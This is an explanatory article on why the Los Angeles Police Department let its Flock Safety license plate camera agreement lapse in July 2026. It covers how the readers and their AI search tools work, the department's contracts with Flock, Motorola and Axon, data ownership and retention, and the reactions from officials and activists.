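# Why the Los Angeles Police Stopped Using Flock License Plate Cameras, and Why Other Communities Have Too

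## What are Flock cameras, and how do police use them?

On July 11, 2026, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) let its agreement with Flock Safety lapse and lost access to 138 Flock license plate cameras. The department cited concerns about civil liberties, privacy and data ownership, but kept its cameras from two other vendors.

Flock cameras are automated license plate readers, or ALPRs. They photograph passing vehicles, convert each plate to text and store the text with the time and place. Garrett Langley, Matt Feury and Paige Todd founded Flock in 2017, according to Wikipedia. The Atlanta-based company sells plate readers, video cameras, gunshot detectors and the software that connects them.

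Much of what the public knows about the Los Angeles system comes from one document, the *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. The commission is the civilian body that oversees the LAPD, and the inspector general is its investigator. The review is dated July 10, one day before the agreement lapsed.

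### One car past one camera

Flock's Falcon camera runs on solar power, starts when it detects motion and sends its pictures over the cell phone network, according to Flock Safety's description for customers (2025). It takes roughly six to 12 still images as a car passes, according to a ZDNET article quoted by beSpacific. Software then finds the license plate in the images, converts its letters and digits into text (optical character recognition) and works out which state issued it.

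A read is the stored record of one plate at one camera. In Los Angeles, each read contains the plate number, date, time, location and a photo. The inspector general wrote that the readers pick up any plate visible to the public, including plates on cars in open driveways.

The software then compares the plate number it read with one or more "hot lists" of plates police are looking for, such as those of stolen cars or missing people. Flock uses the FBI's national list, which the company says is updated at least every 24 hours. The LAPD's system checks databases from the California Department of Justice, the county sheriff's department and the LAPD itself. A plate stays on the state's list until the agency that entered it removes it. Entries that LAPD staff add by hand to their own list expire after three days, and the sheriff's entries don't expire automatically.

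When a scanned plate matches one on the list, an officer gets an alert. Alerts from the readers in LAPD patrol cars appear on the car's computer and do not immediately show why the plate is on the list. The officer has to look that up, and department policy requires the officer to try to verify the record before a stop.

Most cars match nothing. The LAPD's readers produced 210,568,103 reads in August and September 2025, or about 3.5 million a day. Over the same two months the in-car system that the inspector general could examine raised alerts on 5,911 different plates. (The roof-mounted readers left no usable record of what officers did with their alerts, so the two figures don't cover quite the same cameras.)

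The other main use is the historical search, in which police check stored reads to find where a vehicle has been. The system keeps reads that match nothing, so these searches can find vehicles that were not on a hot list at the time. An investigator can search by plate to see where it was read, or by place and time to see which plates were read there. To run a search in Flock's application, an LAPD user typed in a case identifier and a reason, then chose an offense type from a menu. The audit log records these entries, along with who searched, when, and for what. In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Langley, the chief executive, wrote that the company permanently preserves each search in the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered.

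How far back police can search depends on the retention period, which is how long the system keeps reads before deleting them. Flock's default used to be 30 days and is now seven, according to Flock Safety's *7-day deletion by default*, unless the customer or the law sets a different period. A critical account in Techdirt, *Flock Safety Decides To Implement A Few Changes* (2026), points out that agencies can choose a longer one. Los Angeles had done so, and Flock kept the LAPD's data for five years under a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written agreement that sets terms of use, often without the full approval a city contract needs.

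### Where the AI comes in

Reading the plate is the oldest of the machine learning tasks involved, but the software still makes mistakes. *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR* (Lieberman, 2026), a post on Flock's blog, reports an accuracy of over 96 percent for the plate text and over 97 percent for the issuing state, but doesn't describe the tests behind either figure. If the text figure is per plate, up to one plate in 25 is misread. Most of these errors have no effect, because a misread plate triggers an alert only if it matches an entry on a hot list. But Flock processes more than 20 billion reads a month, so even unlikely matches will happen regularly.

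The software also labels each vehicle's make, body type and color, as well as decals, bumper stickers, roof racks, toolboxes, and temporary or missing plates. Flock calls this feature Vehicle Signature and previously called it Vehicle Fingerprint. Thieves swap plates and witnesses rarely remember them, so the feature lets officers search with only a description, such as "dark SUV with a ladder rack." It also lets them search for vehicles by bumper sticker.

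In 2025 Flock added FreeForm, which lets an officer search by typing a description. Flock Safety's launch announcement, *The Future of Investigations*, presented it as a better way to find vehicles. The current product page, *Flock FreeForm*, also covers people, and one of its sample queries is "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". An operator at the Elk Grove police department says there that finding one car sometimes means going through 6,000 results by hand, while FreeForm might return three.

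Police have used the people search at least hundreds of times, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, which reviewed search data from departments around the country. Officers searched for descriptions such as "person on skateboard". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once, and some named the target's race. But TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* describes how WIRED reporters reconstructed part of the software from the code Flock delivers to officers' browsers and found blocks on search terms for race, ethnicity and religion. TechRadar's article came out in September 2026, about two months after 404 Media's. Flock may have added the blocks in between, or the blocks may miss some wordings, but the published evidence doesn't show which.

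None of this involves recognizing faces. Flock Safety's *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security Teams Respond Faster* (2026) explains that the people search uses clothing and accessories. The people search also needs footage from a video camera, whereas a search of the plate readers returns only vehicles. TechRadar gives the same account, and Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* links the people search to Condor, a Flock video camera that can zoom in on people automatically.

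### What Flock confirms and what it disputes

Flock confirms in its current documents that users can search by license plate or vehicle features, type searches for vehicles and people, and receive hot list alerts and alerts when a likely match for a description appears on video. In the same documents, Flock says it does not identify people by their faces, identify who is inside a vehicle, continuously track anyone or give customers live video from a plate reader.

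Flock's denial about live video is its weakest. After the LAPD agreement lapsed, Langley told a local television station that the readers take "a static picture of a car". 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says its ALPRs Don't Do Video* contrasted this with a year of the company's marketing. In June 2025, Flock promised that a free software update would bring live video to all its existing plate readers by the end of the year. In January 2026, a police officer in Dunwoody, Georgia, texted a Flock employee that the feature had been on for about a month. Flock may since have withdrawn it. But if an update can turn a plate reader into a video camera, the separation between searching for cars and searching for people depends on a software setting that Flock can change remotely.

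Techdirt adds that the photos can show drivers and passengers. That is compatible with Flock's statement that it doesn't identify occupants, since a camera can photograph people without identifying them. Even Techdirt doesn't report face recognition as a current feature, though it expects it later.

Police can also use pattern analysis, in which the software searches for vehicles by their behavior rather than starting from a particular plate. Some of these features are long-standing and appear in Flock's own sales material. Schneier's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* quotes a report on a 2024 company presentation about finding vehicles that travel together. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, quoted Flock's marketing for "Convoy Search", which also finds vehicles that travel together, and for a feature that alerts police when a suspect vehicle has been seen in several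 states.

Flock is testing a newer tool, OS Investigate, that goes much further, with a small group of police partners. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* summarizes a WIRED investigation of the tool, which found 19 ready-made prompts for finding patterns. Fourteen of them need no plate, name or physical description. One looks for vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. The tool can then link a plate to names, addresses and relatives. Flock did not dispute the features WIRED described, but said OS Investigate is separate from its plate reader product and may change before release.

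Flock Safety's *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* states that Flock "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals". That is defensible for a single plate reader without face recognition, but hard to reconcile with the full range of products Flock sells or is testing, which includes an alert that goes off when a person in scrubs walks into view.

In Los Angeles, by contrast, the inspector general wrote that the LAPD's system "does not perform analytical functions, identify trends, patterns, or incorporate facial recognition capabilities", and that the department does not use the data for predictive policing, which forecasts likely crime. The review doesn't explain how the office checked this. Vendors do sell such functions. Motorola, which supplies some of the LAPD's readers, advertises in *Vigilant PlateSearch* that its software can show where a vehicle has been and help determine where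 it "may be located in the future". The LAPD may never have bought or switched on these features, or the inspector general may have meant only the cameras and not the search software behind them. Either way, the statement is best read as a description of how the LAPD ran its own system, not of what Flock's or Motorola's products can do elsewhere.

### Why the shared network matters

A single plate reader can show that a car passed one corner. It becomes more useful as other Flock customers share their cameras, because officers can then search more places, and a stolen car or a kidnapper will often leave town. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) describes the size of the network as central to Flock's value. Each customer who leaves makes the subscription a bit less useful to the rest.

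Agencies can share access to their cameras in two ways. A department can give access to specific agencies, as the LAPD did through signed agreements with 15 California agencies, from the Glendale police to the Madera County sheriff. It can also opt in to network lookup, a setting that lets one agency search the cameras of many others across a state or the whole country. Once a department opts in, any other member can search its cameras without asking, including agencies that join later.

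Flock's nationwide search is called National Lookup. According to Flock Safety, officers must enter a complete plate number, so they can't search for every red pickup in the country. *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*, published by the ACLU (Stanley, 2025), reports that Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that 75 percent of its law enforcement customers had enrolled. Massachusetts police who shared with the network opened their data to 7,000 agencies and organizations.

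Flock Safety (2026) told California agencies in an update that it had disabled National Lookup for the whole state in March 2025 and blocked new sharing with out-of-state agencies that June. It acknowledged that some out-of-state sharing had happened before. According to Flock Safety's *Does Flock share data with ICE or federal agencies*, federal agencies lost access to the statewide and national lookups in August 2025 and can now search a department's data only if that department has agreed to share it with them.

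Private customers such as homeowners' associations, shops and apartment complexes can also buy Flock cameras and let the police search their data, though Flock says these customers can't search police data in return. An early ACLU paper argued that such buyers are in effect installing surveillance devices for the authorities as well as for themselves. The paper quotes Langley describing the business in similar terms: "we view the police department as our actual end-user."

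### Flock's business and its rivals

Customers lease the cameras, Security Management reported. An annual subscription covers the hardware, installation and upkeep, according to a Flock Safety brochure, so a city can start without building anything and stop by not renewing. Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products; The Next Web puts the number above 6,000. The company doesn't disclose how many cameras are in use, but volunteers at DeFlock, a project that maps plate readers, estimate that there are more than 100,000. At 20 billion reads a month, each camera would average about 6,700 reads a day, which is plausible for a busy road.

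Investors valued Flock at $7.5 billion in March 2025, and a more recent estimate is $8.4 billion. Langley says drones have replaced plate readers as the fastest-growing part of the business.

Axon, the company behind Tasers and many police body cameras, used to be Flock's partner and is now its competitor. In 2020 it announced an investment in Flock and offered Flock's fixed cameras to its own police customers (Axon, 2020). Five years later it introduced two fixed readers of its own, Outpost and Lightpost (Police1, 2025). *Axon Fusus & Lightpost* (Moore, 2026) explains that Outpost runs on solar power and Lightpost draws its electricity from a street light. Outpost also streams live video and recognizes vehicle features, so in those respects it is at least as capable as Flock's cameras.

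Motorola Solutions entered the market by buying VaaS for $445 million, according to Channel Post MEA's *Motorola Solutions acquires VaaS International*. The purchase included Vigilant Solutions, which serves police, and Digital Recognition Network, which serves commercial customers. In an undated customer story, Motorola Solutions claimed to have the largest private plate database in North America, with more than 35 billion detections.

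The LAPD used all three companies at once. Motorola supplied 160 readers on poles, 140 on the roofs of patrol cars and the equipment for seven trailers. Axon's software read plates through the dashboard cameras of about 1,500 police vehicles. Flock's 138 cameras were about 7 percent of the total but nearly half of those on poles. Officers also had to use Flock's application to search the plates Axon's software had read, because Axon's evidence system could not search by plate.

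## What did the Los Angeles police decide in July 2026?

The LAPD decided to let an expiring agreement with Flock run out instead of renewing it on the old terms. It didn't give up license plate readers or rule out a return to Flock. Three days after the agreement lapsed, department officials told the Police Commission about talks on a new contract.

### How the LAPD came to use Flock's cameras

The Los Angeles police department's relationship with Flock goes back to at least 2019, according to the press notice *Communities Demand End to LAPD Partnership with Flock Safety* (2026) from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that campaigns against police surveillance in Los Angeles. The agreement that lapsed in July 2026 was a three-year memorandum of understanding from 2023, under which Flock gave the department license plate data at no cost.

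Sources give three different dates for that MOU. The inspector general wrote that the two sides signed it on June 11, 2023, and that it ran until June 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers*, also puts its expiration in June. The coalition quotes a public record that gives July 11, 2023. A Los Angeles City Council motion and the local news site Knock LA both give July 23.

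July 11 is almost certainly right, because three years from that date is July 11, 2026, the day the LAPD said the agreement ended. The inspector general also wrote on July 10 that the department still had access to all 298 of its pole cameras, which fits a July expiry better than a June one. His June date is probably a slip, since it has the same day of the month. If June were correct, the LAPD would have used Flock's cameras for a month without an agreement.

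Percy's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* describes the 2023 MOU as an agreement to install 138 cameras, but the inspector general's funding records show that at least 99 of them came later.

Flock lent 50 of these cameras after the Palisades fire of January 2025. They were meant to help the police deter, detect and investigate looting in the fire zone, according to the loan papers, which include Flock Safety's *Order Form* (2025) and a second MOU. Flock would install the cameras, and the LAPD would provide escorts and traffic control. Flock's general counsel signed the papers on January 23, 2025, and the loan was for six months, so it should have ended that summer. The inspector general listed the 50 cameras as still on loan a year later and mentioned no extension.

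The Los Angeles Police Foundation, a nonprofit and the LAPD's largest source of private money, bought the department another 49 cameras with donations from homeowners' associations. The Police Commission approved the gifts between December 2024 and May 2025. The inspector general counted $619,302 in foundation support for plate readers over those months. The coalition says $200,000 of that came from one neighborhood, Cheviot Hills.

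Council District 11, which covers much of the city's coast, paid for the remaining 39, so none of the money for Flock's 138 cameras came from the LAPD's own budget. In 2023, the chief at the time told the commission that he planned to more than double the number of cameras on poles, with increases of 50 percent in each of two consecutive fiscal years. Gifts and loans supplied much of that growth.

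### Questions, a $1 contract and a motion

On March 3, 2026, Commissioner Jeff Skobin asked the LAPD to report on its relationship with Flock. He wanted to know how the department could be "so confident" that federal agents weren't using its data for immigration arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body* (2026). Chief Jim McDonnell agreed, and said he had also ordered an internal audit after news reports that a "configuration error" by Flock had opened Ventura County's plate data to federal and out-of-state agencies. A wider study of the LAPD's plate readers was already under way, almost certainly the one the inspector general published in July.

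Several dozen activists gathered outside police headquarters the same morning to demand that the department cut ties with Flock. The coalition had been demanding this for some time, and had written to the commission exactly a year earlier to dispute what the department had told it about data sharing.

On April 28, Skobin asked about $3.4 million in funding for plate readers. During the discussion, Commander Randy Goddard disclosed that the city attorney's office was drafting a $1 contract with Flock, according to Knock LA's *LA City Attorney Pursues $1 Contract with Flock Safety*. The contract would not buy any cameras. The price was probably set at $1 to make the contract binding, since contracts normally require each side to give something and a dollar is commonly used when an arrangement is otherwise free.

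Goddard also said the contract had to state that the LAPD owned the data and that Flock could not share, look at or analyze it without written permission. Without that language, he told the commissioners, "we will not accept that contract". He added that the department was still researching which vendor best met the city's terms.

In May, the department came under pressure from outside. On May 6, the coalition sued to obtain the LAPD's agreements with Flock. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *LAPD sued over Flock Safety license plate cameras* reported that the coalition had requested the agreements in February 2024 and said it had received only one expired document from 2025. That document was presumably the MOU for the Palisades loan. On May 8, Mayor Karen Bass called the cameras "important" and said that sharing their data with immigration agencies was "unacceptable".

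Then, on May 29, Councilmember Ysabel Jurado introduced a motion to stop the LAPD's use of Flock. She proposed that the City Council:

- ask the Police Commission not to sign any new agreement or start any pilot program with Flock
- have the LAPD report on its Flock contracts, the location of the cameras and any access by outside agencies
- ask the city attorney whether data sharing by Flock had broken the city's sanctuary law, which bars the use of city resources for federal immigration enforcement
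- have the LAPD plan the removal of the existing cameras, with a timeline.

The motion went to the council's Public Safety Committee. In mid-July Jurado was still asking the committee to hear it, so the council had taken no position when the MOU expired.

### July 10 to July 14

The inspector general published his report on Friday, July 10, and made three recommendations. The first was to suspend new plate reader deployments and contracts until the city had heard from the public and reassessed its vendors and data practices. He also recommended that, if the LAPD kept using the technology, the commission be required to approve a formal agreement with every vendor, even where no money changed hands. This would cover arrangements like the free MOU and the Palisades loan.

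His second recommendation was a yearly audit of whether staff used the systems for authorized purposes, with a clear warning that misuse could lead to discipline. The third was a standard way to record traffic stops that began with an alert, because existing records were too poor to show what officers had done.

He did not recommend switching off existing cameras or ending the relationship with Flock. The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety* says the audit pushed the department to stop using Flock until better rules were in place, which may well be true even though the audit's recommendation was narrower.

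News of the decision broke that evening. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD ending agreement with surveillance company Flock Safety* (2026) reported that the agreement would expire on Saturday and the department would lose access to the cameras. The LAPD told the station it had asked Flock to re-examine the contract's language on how data is collected and used.

The agreement lapsed on Saturday, July 11. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements* gives the most specific account of the failed talks. The two sides could not agree on data ownership, data sharing or privacy. The LAPD also wanted to impose civil penalties on Flock if the data reached outside agencies that don't follow state and local law, such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The size of the proposed penalties was not public.

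On Tuesday, July 14, the Police Commission approved the inspector general's findings and all three recommendations. It suspended the addition of new cameras and new contracts for every vendor, though the readers that Motorola and Axon were already running could stay on. *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026), published by MyNewsLA, presents this as a vote to suspend Flock's cameras, but the LAPD had already lost access to them.

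### What went dark and what stayed on

The table combines the inspector general's inventory with the effect of the lapse.

| Readers | Vendor | Number | Who paid | LAPD access after July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poles, Pacific Palisades | Flock | 50 | Free loan from Flock | Lost |
| Poles, West Los Angeles | Flock | 49 | Police Foundation, from homeowners' donations | Lost |
| Poles, Council District 11 | Flock | 39 | Council District 11 | Lost |
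| Poles, Devonshire | Motorola | 100 | Council District 12 | Kept |
| Poles, 18 other police areas | Motorola | 60 | LAPD, with a federal grant | Kept |
| Patrol car roofs | Motorola | 140 | LAPD | Kept |
| Trailers | Motorola | 7 | LAPD, partly with a federal grant | Kept |
| Inside police vehicles | Axon | About 1,500 | LAPD | Kept, though plate searches may have stopped |

The LAPD therefore went from 298 pole cameras to 160 but kept its readers on vehicles. About 140 patrol cars have both a Motorola reader on the roof and an Axon reader inside, so close to 1,500 cars have plate readers, not 1,640.

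The loss fell almost entirely on one side of the city. Flock's cameras were on the Westside, and the inspector general lists no Motorola pole cameras in West Los Angeles. That area appears to have lost every fixed reader the police could search there. Devonshire, in the San Fernando Valley, kept 100. (The federal grant behind the LAPD's other 60 pole cameras came from the Department of Homeland Security, which is also ICE's parent agency.)

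The lapse may also have affected cameras that Flock didn't supply. Officers had relied on Flock's application to search the plates read by Axon's in-car cameras. Those cameras could still send officers alerts, which go through Axon's software. But unless the department arranged a substitute, investigators could no longer look up where the cameras in those 1,500 vehicles had read a given plate. For historical searches, that could be a bigger loss than Flock's 138 cameras. It's unclear whether investigators lost these searches, because the LAPD's statements in July covered only the loss of Flock's cameras.

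Flock's cameras probably kept recording, though this is also unclear. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract with Flock* (2026) explains that Flock owned the cameras and the LAPD had a right of access. Rogelberg reported that the data remained in the cloud, where the LAPD could not access it, and that officers would regain access under a new contract. FOX 11 could not establish on July 11 how many cameras, if any, would be turned off, and no July report describes crews removing them.

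If the cameras did keep running, they were still recording the plates of drivers on the Westside, but LAPD officers could not search the records. ABC7 gave a retention period of seven to 30 days, but the period for Los Angeles was five years, so years of older plate records would still have been on Flock's servers when the agreement ended.

### Why the department did it

Dean Gialamas, the LAPD's chief information officer, told ABC7 that the department was not renewing its deal with Flock "because of serious concerns around civil liberties and civil rights issues", especially privacy and the data the cameras collect. He said the department had decided to stop using Flock until a contract could settle those concerns. In a statement quoted by CALÓ News, the department cited "a lack of clarity" about data ownership, security, privacy, sharing and what Flock would have to report after a breach.

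McDonnell put more weight on keeping the technology. At the July 14 meeting, he called plate readers "a very valuable investigative tool" and said the department also had a responsibility to protect privacy and secure the information. Goddard called them "a proven public safety tool" at the same meeting. Neither official suggested that the cameras themselves were the problem. The LAPD denied that it had used Flock to help immigration authorities.

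Flock said that the decision came as a "surprise" and that further talks could clear up "current misconceptions", which its published statement doesn't identify. It is hard to fully believe that Flock was surprised, because Goddard had announced in April that the LAPD would refuse a contract without control of its data, and the expiry date had been fixed for three years. Flock may have expected the department to extend the old MOU while the lawyers kept talking, and been surprised only by the timing.

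The coalition rejected the LAPD's account. "This happened because the people organized," said Grace Zhang, one of its organizers, in Knock LA's *LAPD Suspends Contract with Flock Safety For Now*. Zhang argued that the department was trying to keep using plate readers by getting "a cleaner contract, a quieter contract", and had not suddenly begun to care about privacy. Knock LA's reporter is also a community organizer, and the article is openly sympathetic to the coalition, which has an interest in taking credit for the suspension.

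Jurado also saw the decision as support for her side, saying in *Councilmember Ysabel Jurado Issues Statement Following LAPD's Pause of Flock Safety Technology* (2026) that it confirmed why she had introduced her motion. She wanted a full public accounting before the city signed with Flock or any similar company. Her questions included whether anyone had run searches for immigration authorities, what part private donations had played in building the network, and what would happen to the data already collected.

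The office of Council District 13 was more skeptical in its newsletter, *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026). It wrote that many residents had welcomed the end of the contract, only to learn at the July 14 meeting that the LAPD "isn't walking away from Flock". It also questioned how well plate readers work, citing the inspector general's count of 161 alerts for cars that turned out not to be stolen. The newsletter is right that the break was partial, but the LAPD hadn't hidden this. Gialamas had described the decision as temporary from the start, and FOX 11 reported on July 11 that negotiations were continuing.

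These accounts can be reconciled. The LAPD's objections to Flock's terms were real and predated the July announcement, since the conditions Goddard listed in April were largely the ones the department demanded in July. But those objections alone can't explain why the department acted in 2026, because it had accepted Flock's terms for three years. The California State Auditor had told the LAPD in 2020 to put data safeguards into its agreements with plate reader vendors, and the inspector general repeated the advice in 2026.

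The LAPD had previously acted only after outside scrutiny. The same 2020 audit found that the department had no explicit policy for its plate readers, even though all 13,000 employees could access 320 million stored images, according to Knock LA. The LAPD adopted its first policy that December, 16 years after it began using the technology.

By the summer of 2026, Flock was under much more scrutiny. University of Washington researchers had reported in October 2025 that federal agencies could reach local Flock data without the local police knowing. A commissioner was asking questions in public, the coalition had sued, and a councilmember wanted the cameras removed. Then, one day before the old agreement ran out, the inspector general issued a report recommending against new contracts. The commission had not yet adopted that advice, but renewing on July 11 would have meant signing with Flock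 against it. Most likely, the expiry date forced a decision, and outside pressure had made the old terms too hard to accept again. The published evidence doesn't show which pressure mattered most inside the department.

### Talks on a new contract

At the July 14 meeting, the LAPD confirmed that it was working with Flock on a new agreement. Rogelberg reported that under the agreement, the department would own all the data and metadata (details such as each image's time and place) that Flock's cameras collect. Flock would not be allowed to share the data or use it to train AI. The department had also been seeking the civil penalties, which would give Flock a financial reason to keep its promises.

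Flock said it hoped to "resume our successful partnership with the department soon". Better contract terms could satisfy the department and perhaps the commission. But the coalition opposed any new contract, however strict, because its members want the LAPD to stop using plate readers altogether. Better terms also might not satisfy Jurado, whose motion asked for a plan to take the cameras down.

The commission's vote let the negotiations continue, but the LAPD could not sign a contract until the city had gathered public comment and reassessed its vendors. The commission would then have to approve the contract, even if it cost only $1. LAist reported that the inspector general had scheduled a public meeting for July 30 to hear residents' views. By autumn, the LAPD also had a pilot with Axon.

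## Who controlled the data from the Los Angeles cameras?

Control of the data depended on which company's camera took the picture. The LAPD's contract with Motorola tightly limited what Motorola could do with the data. The LAPD's contract with Axon established who owned the data but left other questions open. Its main agreement with Flock let Flock use the data for any purpose. When officers used Flock's application to search license plate reads from Axon's cameras, no written agreement covered what Flock could see.

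### What each agreement allowed

The table draws on the inspector general's review and, for the 2025 loan, on the text of the agreement itself.

| Agreement | What the LAPD got | What it left open or gave the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola contract, 2022 | No release of data outside the LAPD without its written order, and none to ICE; a yearly audit of the vendor | A written order could release data to agencies other than ICE |
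| Axon contract, 2022 | Sole ownership, security, export and deletion of data | Retention, searches, sharing with other police agencies |
| Flock MOU, 2023 | Free access to Flock's service | Flock kept its rights to the recordings and could use the data for any purpose |
| Flock loan MOU, 2025 | Sole ownership; export of data within three business days | Permanent use of anonymized data by Flock; no duty to report a breach |
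| Searches of Axon's reads through Flock | Nothing in writing | Everything, including Flock's own access |

The Motorola contract, which runs until June 2027, is the strictest. Only the commanding officer of the LAPD's technology bureau can authorize a release of data, and that officer cannot authorize one to ICE. This ban does not cover Customs and Border Protection, the other main immigration enforcement agency, so the officer could in principle order a release to it in writing, although state law also restricts such sharing. The LAPD can audit Motorola's privacy and security program once a year with 30 days' notice.

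Axon's contract makes the LAPD the "sole and exclusive owner" of the data and prohibits Axon from sharing it. But it doesn't specify how long to keep plate reads, how officers may search them or how the LAPD may share them with other police agencies. It also doesn't mention California's plate reader laws.

The 2023 Flock agreement is harder to reconcile with Flock's public position that customers own their data. The likely explanation is that the LAPD wasn't an ordinary customer under the agreement. According to a public record quoted by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2026), Flock agreed to provide "its ALPR data" to the department. In other words, the LAPD was getting access to someone else's system. Knock LA reported in May 2026 that private entities owned all the Flock cameras in the city.

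That explanation doesn't cover every camera. Council District 11 transferred the money for its 39 cameras to the LAPD, which sent a purchase order to the city's General Services Division. When the inspector general asked for any contracts or other agreements covering the Flock cameras, the department could not produce documents that set out the data-sharing terms, so the city could not show who controlled the data from cameras it had paid for.

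Flock Safety's loan agreement for the Palisades cameras was better for the LAPD because it made the department the owner of the data and barred Flock from selling or leasing it. But the agreement covered only up to 50 loaned cameras, so the ownership clause didn't cover data from the other 88. After the agreement's six months ended, the published documents show no agreement in force that gave the LAPD ownership of anything Flock's cameras recorded.

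The loan agreement gave Flock a permanent, worldwide right to use anonymized data, including to train machine learning software. Flock had to remove identifying details irreversibly, so that no one could identify a person "directly or indirectly". That is hard to do with location records, because travel patterns can identify people. If a truck with an unusual rack stops outside the same house every night, the pattern can point to its owner even after Flock removes the plate number. The agreement left the method to "commercially available standards" and did not state how the LAPD could check the result.

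The inspector general wrote that this agreement had no provisions for data breaches or other liability caused by Flock. He was right that nothing in it required Flock to report a breach. But he seems to have overlooked a clause in which Flock agreed to defend the city against claims arising from Flock's own acts or from defective equipment or software, and to cover the city's legal fees.

### Why the terms got weaker

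The 2022 Motorola and Axon contracts at least partly followed the State Auditor's advice to add data safeguards. A year later, the LAPD accepted an agreement that let Flock use the data for any purpose.

One difference is how the city approved them. The police chief and the city attorney at the time signed both the Motorola and the Axon contracts. On the 2025 loan agreement, the space for the city attorney's signature was blank in the copy that the inspector general reviewed. (The coalition told Knock LA that City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto had signed off on the loan. She may have approved it without signing, but the document doesn't support the claim.)

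Free equipment probably made it easier to skip the usual legal review. This would explain why the inspector general wants the Police Commission to approve even free agreements. The weak terms were also hard for outsiders to notice. According to Knock LA, the 2023 agreement became public through a lawsuit that the coalition filed about two months before the agreement expired.

### Why owning a read is not the same as controlling it

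When a Flock camera in West Los Angeles photographs a car, it sends the license plate record to Flock's servers. If the contract makes the LAPD the owner of that record, the department can demand a copy and forbid Flock to sell the record. But the sharing settings in Flock's application determine who can find it.

If those settings let a police department in another county search the camera, an officer there can type in the plate number and learn that the car was in West Los Angeles at 8:10. This can happen even though Flock hasn't sold anything and the LAPD still owns the read, and deleting the read the next day won't undo it. To control the read, the LAPD has to decide who can search it and check what those people search for.

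Flock says customers can do both, because they choose who has access and can review searches in the audit log. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* reports, however, that a police commander in Dayton, Ohio, turned on automated sharing without the authorization the city required for sharing reads outside the department. Outside agencies then ran about 7,100 immigration-related searches that could have included Dayton's cameras. The city couldn't determine how many of those searches returned a read from Dayton.

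A better contract with Flock would not have prevented that, because the police department itself made the mistake. A contract matters more when the vendor opens access to the data, as Flock reportedly did by mistake in Ventura County.

Owning the data also doesn't necessarily give a customer complete copies or exclusive use of it. Stanley, of the ACLU, cites a report by the website HaveIBeenFlocked that Flock appears to give customers low-resolution copies without metadata such as time stamps. If that is correct, the LAPD could own the West Los Angeles read but receive a copy that didn't show when the car passed. Stanley also criticizes a newer clause in Flock's standard terms that gives the company a "perpetual" right to use customer data to "support and improve" its services, even after a customer leaves.

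### The gap between Axon and Flock

When an officer typed a plate into Flock's application, it also retrieved any matching reads from Evidence.com, where Axon stores the LAPD's video evidence and plate reads.

The LAPD had no written agreement with either company on how to protect the data along the way. The inspector general concluded that Flock's access to Axon's data was "unknown". He described the connection as a "one way query and data retrieval", which suggests that Flock fetched results when an officer asked for them and may have handled only those reads. The published evidence doesn't settle whether Flock worked this way or copied all the reads to make them searchable. If it copied them all, it would have held a second set of location records from most of the LAPD's patrol fleet.

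The 2023 agreement makes this more serious because, by the inspector general's account, it gave Flock rights to any data "provided through Flock", which is broad enough to cover Axon's reads when they appeared in Flock's application. The LAPD could have argued that its contract with Axon made it the sole owner of the data, but it might have had trouble enforcing that contract against Flock, which wasn't a party to it.

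This gap may also explain the $1 contract that Goddard disclosed in April. The contract would not buy any cameras, so Knock LA inferred that it covered something else. It could be for the search software, but neither the LAPD nor Flock has confirmed this.

The arrangement also made the LAPD dependent on Flock to search both Flock's cameras and the in-car readers the department had bought from a competitor. The board that oversees Berkeley's police raised a related concern about proposals to put the city's plate readers, fixed cameras, community video and drones on Flock's platform (Berkeley PAB, 2026).

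### Five years of storage

Axon and Motorola keep the LAPD's reads for five years. Officers can search the most recent two years themselves, but they must make a special request to a manager of the plate reader system for older reads. This limits casual searches through old records.

The inspector general says Flock also kept data for five years, and he mentions no two-year limit on searches. He cites a clause from the loan agreement, which let officers search and download the footage for the whole retention period. It's less certain what governed the 88 cameras outside the loan.

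At the rate the LAPD's cameras scanned plates in August and September 2025, five years of storage would hold more than six billion plate reads, about 20 times the number of images in the system in 2020.

Chad Marlow of the ACLU argued in LAist's *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* that police who only want to find cars on a hot list could delete the data within minutes. He said some cities that use Flock already delete each plate after checking it against their hot lists. Police would still get alerts but could no longer search past records, which the LAPD values for follow-up investigations. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether those searches justify keeping records on millions of drivers who aren't suspected of anything. Even if they do, the case for keeping records for five years is weaker than the case for a few weeks, and the LAPD's own two-year limit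 suggests that officers rarely need the oldest records.

The loan agreement was also unclear about what would happen to the data when the arrangement ended. One clause required Flock to keep all data for five years. Another allowed the LAPD to download its data on termination, before Flock deleted it. The agreement didn't specify which clause prevailed, and the LAPD hasn't said publicly whether it downloaded anything when its access ended in July 2026.

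### Fifteen partners and no audits of them

LAPD policy allows the department to share license plate reads only with local law enforcement agencies that have signed an agreement. The 15 partners include nearby departments such as Torrance and Alhambra, but also Hayward and Livermore in the San Francisco Bay Area. All signed the same terms, which require them to keep the data secure and not pass it on. The agreements typically last three years.

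The agreements don't require partners to audit their own searches, and the LAPD doesn't regularly inspect them either. The inspector general wrote that any violation the department identified would end the agreement, but that is a weak deterrent if no one is looking for violations. An officer at a partner agency could look up a plate for a federal agent and pass on the result by phone, and the LAPD would probably learn of it only from a journalist or a whistleblower.

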